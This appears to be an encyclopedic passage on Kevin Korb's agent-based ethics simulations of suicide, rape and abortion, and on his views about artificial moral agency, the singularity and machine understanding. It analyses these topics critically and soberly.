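Mascaro, Korb and Nicholson (2001), in *Suicide as an evolutionary stable strategy*, studied a more extreme sacrifice. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can spread. Suicide could meet this condition by helping the agent's kin. Suppose an old agent can expect only 0.1 more offspring, and its death would leave enough food for four of its children to have 0.1 more offspring each. Each child shares half the parent's genes, so the gain to those genes is 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2, twice the loss.

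In the simulations, suicide was stable when it depended on old age and scarce food. The deaths left more food for agents with more reproductive years left, and average health rose, which helped the group survive seasonal droughts. The book also examines a rival explanation, mutation accumulation, in which harmful behaviour late in life persists because selection hardly acts on the old.

The experimenters designed these conditions so that suicide would benefit the group, and they found that evolution then maintained it. According to Lasquety-Reyes, they also concluded that suicide could be ethical in extreme scarcity. That conclusion does not carry over to people, because the model has no lasting memories, emotions or human relationships and so leaves out the grief and most of the other harm that a suicide causes.

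### Parental investment, rape and abortion

Parental investment is what a parent devotes to one offspring at the expense of others it might have. In many species females invest more, and the book tests five explanations for this. One is that the sex that has already invested more has more to lose by leaving, and another is that males are less certain which offspring are theirs. The experiments on rape and abortion then examine the effects of differences in investment.

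In the model, rape means any mating without consent. The authors drew on a controversial dispute in evolutionary psychology between researchers who held that rape is a heritable adaptation and others who held that it is a by-product of other traits. Stocker notes that the simulation assumed the first view. It also gave females the larger burden of raising offspring, which left them in poorer health and less interested in consensual mating.

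Under those assumptions, males evolved to commit rape more often than females did. Mascaro, Korb and Nicholson (2002), in *Parental Investment and Reproductive Strategies*, called this "clear support" for the view that unequal investment causes the difference between the sexes. The result supports that view only if the behaviour is heritable, and the experiment did not test the view against the by-product explanation. When attempts were more likely to fail, both the rate of rape and the difference between the sexes were lower.

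The experimenters also chose the utilities. Lasquety-Reyes reports that a rape was assigned −70 units for the victim and +5 for the perpetrator, and a failed attempt −10 and −15. The probability of failure was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, depending on the experiment. These figures alone give each attempt an average value of −45, −35 or −29 units, before any effects on health or the cost of raising a child. So the experimenters' choice of utilities already implied that rape lowers welfare.

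In a further, more informative experiment, the authors removed the direct loss of utility to victims, and total utility was still lower than in worlds without rape. Females lost more health than males and had to adopt less effective strategies. The authors concluded that the wrong goes beyond the immediate suffering. But people who condemn rape are usually thinking of the violation of the victim, which this version leaves out. If total utility had been higher in worlds with rape, readers would rightly have rejected the measure and kept their moral judgement.

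In that experiment, total utility was lower even where rape was the fitter strategy. Reproductive success and welfare can therefore diverge, and the researchers did not treat what evolves as good.

The results on abortion were mixed:

| Food supply | Investment needed after birth | Effect of abortion on total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Various | None, or slightly negative |
| Periodic drought | 20 units | Negative |
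| Periodic drought | 150 or 300 units | Positive |

In the last case abortion also had an evolutionary advantage, presumably because a parent that ended a pregnancy during a drought saved its health to reproduce later in better conditions. The experimenters set the droughts and the costs, and found how the effect changed with them. But disagreement about abortion is largely about the moral status of the foetus and a woman's rights over her body, and comparing totals does not settle either question.

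### Can a simulation be an experiment?

The authors claimed to be founding "a new experimental science". They held that a simulation could provide the same kind of knowledge as experiments on people, which were out of the question for these subjects. Their argument relied on a homomorphism, a mapping from the real process to a simpler one that preserves how one state leads to the next. For example, the model might give a hungry animal and an ill one the same health score. That simplification is harmless if both animals would then behave as the model predicts for that score.

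Philosophers disagree about whether simulations are experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes one camp that sees simulation as a continuation of mathematical modelling and another that stresses its likeness to experiment. In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, Beisbart (2017) argues that they are not, because an experimenter intervenes on a system and observes how it reacts. The Monash researchers intervened on a program, and whether a human society would react in the same way depends on the homomorphism between the two, which needs evidence from outside the program.

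Korb accepted that need, agreeing in his review of *Calculated Surprises*, Johannes Lenhard's 2019 book on simulation, that validation ties a model to the real world. He added the Bayesian point that a simulation gains strong support when independent observation confirms a surprising result. His example was a simulation that produced a gold nanowire, contradicting the theory behind the model, before a physical experiment produced a real one.

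In *Agent-based computer simulation and ethics*, Sterner (2012) found too little of this evidence in *Evolving Ethics*. He objected that the book did not acknowledge or analyse the extensive research on ageing, rape, suicide and abortion as subjects in themselves. He also noted that a model can be validated by reliable predictions even if its structure does not match reality, an approach the book did not mention. Without either kind of check, the simulations show how a behaviour could evolve, but they are weak evidence that it evolved that way in humans.

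The simulations also could not show that total utility is the right standard, since the authors chose it before they began. They defended utilitarianism by philosophical argument, and one section of the book treats metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, as unresolvable. They answered the complaint that their models were too simple with "go forth and simulate better!" That is a fair answer to a complaint about missing detail, but adding detail would not determine which utilities to enter.

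An alternative discussed in the book is to let the utilities evolve, which Korb pursued in a 2016 paper with two other colleagues. The programmer would not have to choose every value, but agents might come to value whatever helped them reproduce, and utility would no longer be an independent check on fitness.

### Reception and later work

Stocker was much more favourable than Sterner. He judged that "the science is strong" and that the authors had been open about their assumptions, but warned that the experimental chapters require close reading. Lasquety-Reyes, despite his objections, credits the book with the first agent-based simulation of an ethical theory, and Mazreku uses it as the representative example of the field.

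More recent work has built the ethical theory into the agents. In *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024) simulated societies whose members score every available move by a rule based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, by pure altruism or by pure egoism. The utilitarian societies were more than twice as likely to survive as the others and gathered three times the resources. Societies that mixed utilitarians and egoists began to do well once about 40% of the agents were utilitarian. *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* cites Sterner's review when criticising earlier simulations but does not cite *Evolving Ethics* itself.

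## Views on moral machines, machine understanding and the singularity

Korb's simulated agents could raise or lower one another's welfare, but nobody would have blamed them for their actions. In *Ethics of AI*, a six-page encyclopedia entry, Korb (2007) considered machines that might deserve blame. He asked whether people can build an ethical AI and whether they can build an AI ethically. He wrote the entry alone, so its views are not necessarily Nicholson's. He raised the same two questions at a conference on the singularity in Australia in September 2010.

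### Can an AI be ethical, and can people build one ethically?

Whether people can build an ethical AI depends on what kinds of AI are possible. Korb named moral, immoral and amoral ones. A chess program would be amoral, since it takes no account of how anyone ought to be treated. The builders' conduct raises the separate question of whether people can build an AI ethically, since they might do wrong by making it carelessly or by making it at all.

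For most technology, these questions have little to do with each other. A knife manufacturer can treat its workers well or badly, but nobody asks whether the knife is ethical. The usual defence of such products is that technology is neutral and only its use is right or wrong. Korb illustrated this with "guns don't kill people, people kill people", a slogan of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. He allowed that the argument "might conceivably apply" to much technology. It would fit some of his own work, such as a 2019 paper, listed by the University of Melbourne, on Bayesian networks for defence decisions. A person decides what to do with the probabilities the network supplies.

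Korb thought the argument failed for a genuine, autonomous AI, because such a machine would arguably be an artificial moral agent, able to act ethically or unethically itself. If it did wrong, there might be no user who had chosen the act and could be blamed. Its builders would therefore have to consider what the machine might choose to do, as well as what customers might do with it. He concluded that this possibility raises moral problems "that no other technology can".

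The two questions then become hard to separate. For an act utilitarian, which Korb was, whether it is right to build the machine depends on how likely it is to behave well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ethical machine would bring a benefit of 100 units and an unethical one a loss of 20,000. If the chance of ethical behaviour is 99%, the expected value of building it is:

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −101

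Building the machine would be wrong. At 99.9% the expected value is about +80, and building it would be right. The builders have to estimate the machine's conduct to judge their own.

But a machine can fail to be neutral without being a moral agent. A bank's program that learns from biased records may turn away good borrowers even though neither the bank nor the programmer wanted that, and nobody would call the program a moral agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers bias under AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and artificial moral agency separately, under AI systems as subjects.

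Korb's claim sets AI apart from other technology because an AI that was a moral agent could be blamed alongside its makers. Parents also create moral agents, and most people do not hold them responsible for everything their adult children do. But engineers have far more control over a design than parents have over a child's character, and a manufacturer can sell thousands of copies of that design. If a manufacturer could pass the blame to its product, it would have less reason to make the product safe.

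### From autonomy to moral agency

The argument depends on the step from autonomy to moral agency, which Korb qualified with "arguably". The main objection is that "autonomous" has two meanings. To an engineer, a machine is autonomous if it works without a person controlling each action, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. This is not enough for moral agency, since a fox also chooses its prey without outside control and nobody considers it wicked. To a moral philosopher, an autonomous being governs itself by reasons that it can recognise and weigh. Such a machine would be a moral agent almost by definition, but whether anyone could build one is an open question.

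The philosopher James Moor made finer distinctions in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, an article in Philosophy Now. Some robots only have good or bad effects, as any machine can. Others have safety built into their design, like an aircraft's autopilot. Moor called a robot an explicit ethical agent if it could work out what to do from ethical considerations, and a full ethical agent if it also had consciousness, intentions and free will, as people do. He focused on explicit ethical robots, which he thought philosophically interesting "but not so sophisticated that they might never exist".

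One of Korb's illustrations is Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who acts on three ethical laws and cannot kill a human even when ordered to. Robby is clever and works without supervision. But Korb holds that a moral agent must be capable of both ethical and unethical behaviour, and Robby cannot commit at least the worst kind of wrong. The more completely engineers rule out bad behaviour, the less their machine resembles a moral agent in Korb's sense, though they may well prefer such a machine.

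In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) sets a less demanding standard, defining such agents as AI systems that can recognise morally relevant factors and take them into account in their decisions and actions. A hospital robot that weighs a patient's privacy against the risk of a fall could meet this standard without being conscious, though punishing it for a bad choice would still make little sense.

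Korb's utilitarianism suggests a way to defend the step. If only an act's effect on welfare matters, a machine could act rightly or wrongly without being conscious. But by this standard the simple agents in *Evolving Ethics* were already moral agents, and they had nothing like the genuine intelligence Korb was discussing. Utilitarians also distinguish a wrong act from a blameworthy agent, and the neutrality argument is about who deserves blame.

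The step is more plausible for a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's. Such a machine could understand a promise, foresee that breaking it would hurt someone, and give its reasons for breaking it anyway. Anyone who still denied it was a moral agent would probably say it lacked consciousness or free will. A functionalist would expect a machine with the right organisation to be conscious, whereas Searle held that a program could never be enough to make it so. Whether a machine can be guilty of anything therefore depends partly on who is right about the Chinese room.

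### The singularity

The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve their own intelligence so fast that no one can foresee the outcome. The basic argument comes from I. J. Good, the statistician who worked on the raven paradox before Korb did. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

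That depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. If a machine takes two years to design a successor twice as capable, and each successor does the same in half the time, the designs take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. Infinitely many would be finished within four years, unless some physical limit stopped the process. But if the first successor is 10% better than the original machine, the next 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on, the improvements never stop, yet no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the original. Good's argument does not establish which case is closer to the truth.

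Korb took part in several public discussions of the singularity. He spoke at a conference in September 2010 that another speaker, Nguyen (2010), described in *2010 Australian Singularity Summit Talk* as the first Singularity Summit outside America. The next summit was at RMIT University in Melbourne in August 2011. Its organisers, Humanity+ @ Melbourne, announced in *'The Future of Technology' Singularity Summit 2011* (2011) that on present trends computers would have more powerful "brains" than humans within 25 years. Korb's topic on the programme was "Bayesian Artificial Intelligence", the title of his textbook. His presence does not show that he accepted the organisers' forecast, and his ethical questions would arise however long it took to build a moral machine.

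A panel reposted in IEET's *Automating Science* (2015) was closer to Korb's own research. He and three others, including the philosopher John Wilkins and the logician Greg Restall, discussed whether science can be automated and what that would imply, including for the singularity. Korb had worked on automating science since his dissertation. The problem bears directly on Good's argument, because a machine that designs better machines has to do research. Causal discovery programs automate one part of research, but they depend on people to decide what to measure, and a machine that needed that help could not set off Good's explosion by itself.

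In August 2017 the AI researcher Toby Walsh hosted a conversation in Melbourne about superintelligence, or intelligence far beyond any human's. UNSW billed Korb as a speaker alongside Jan Feyereisl of GoodAI, a company that aimed to develop general AI "as fast as possible". It advertised three questions: whether computers will become superintelligent, whether they will improve themselves recursively, and where it will all end. The announcement doesn't include the speakers' answers, so it is evidence only of Korb's interest in the subject.

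### Primitive machine understanding

Korb gave a talk called "Primitive Machine Understanding" for *Can we build machines that understand instead of merely predict?*, an event for Future Day (1 March). The announcement gives no year. In the abstract, he wrote that the public worried about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, might appear and what it might do. He thought experts worried less "because they know we're a long ways off yet".

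He added that the field was also a long way from what he called artificial primitive intelligence, and that researchers had no idea what it would look like. In his view, they had never thought seriously about what intelligence is, in nature or in machines, and had rushed off in many directions without a goal.

Korb expected the technologies the field had produced to transform civilisation, unless politics or global warming got in the way. But he compared them to the spin-offs of NASA's moon programme, among which he counted miniaturised computers, solar cells and cochlear implants. These were useful but they were not the moon, and he suggested that "it might be good sometime to think about where the moon is at".

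Korb's forecast that AGI is far off is a separate claim from the complaint that nobody understands intelligence. People can build things they do not understand, and evolution produced intelligent animals without understanding anything. Ignorance about intelligence also makes any forecast about AGI less certain, including Korb's.

Not all experts agreed with Korb. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who was also on the Future Day programme, had said that building artificial brains far more intelligent than people was "only a question of time".

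The complaint has more merit, although Korb overstated it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, much as minimum message length favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions. So some researchers had thought seriously about what intelligence is. But both proposals are ways of judging performance, and neither explains how intelligence works or what its simplest form would be.

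The organisers of the event expected machines that understood to grasp cause and effect and to give intelligible explanations. The forged X-ray in the lung-cancer example would fool a program that had learned only which X-rays go with cancer, whereas a causal network can treat the forgery as an intervention. This goes slightly beyond prediction, but a person must first record in the network that someone has tampered with the film. Wilkins, who also spoke, proposed asking instead whether people who understand something are doing what machine learning systems do.

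### Ethical choice and the ChatGPT dialogue

Korb wrote his most recent work on these subjects after leaving Monash, where he had become an associate professor and reader, according to Monash Lens' *Kevin Korb*. He is now an honorary senior fellow in a school of history and philosophy at Melbourne. Monash University does not list him among its emeritus professors of information technology.

Two of his later works concern machine ethics. *Mechanical Eudaimonia* (2021) is a conference paper whose title uses Aristotle's word for a flourishing life. *On Possible and Impossible AI Ethics* appeared in March 2022 in *The Reasoner* (vol. 16, no. 2), in the section "The Reasoner Speculates".

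In a published dialogue with ChatGPT, Korb described himself as a functionalist and distinguished making an ethical choice from behaving well because of programming. The distinction answers part of the objection to his 2007 argument, since a machine that only follows good rules, however independently, would not count as a moral agent.

Two hospital robots might both refuse to give a patient a dangerous dose of morphine. The first checks the order against a table of maximum doses. The second estimates what the dose would do to this patient and weighs the harm against the relief. On an ordinary ward they behave identically. But if a dying patient is in severe pain and has built up a tolerance to the drug, the first robot still refuses, while the second may give the dose. Only the second is doing anything like choosing, because its decision changes when the reasons for and against the dose change.

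Engineers programmed both robots, though, and this creates a difficulty for a functionalist, who thinks that what a mental state does matters, not where it came from. People also owe much of their character to genes and upbringing, and they still make choices. So a machine's good behaviour coming from its makers does not by itself rule out ethical choice. The difference has to lie in how the machine works now, for instance whether it can weigh reasons, notice when a rule gives a bad result, and revise the rule.

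ChatGPT's statements about itself cannot settle whether it works that way, because OpenAI trained it to answer questions about its nature. Whether it denies or claims that it makes ethical choices, its answer may reflect that training. A better test would be to change the morally relevant facts of a case, as with the morphine, and check whether the decision changes for the right reasons. Someone who shares Searle's view could accept every result and still deny that the machine had understood the choice.
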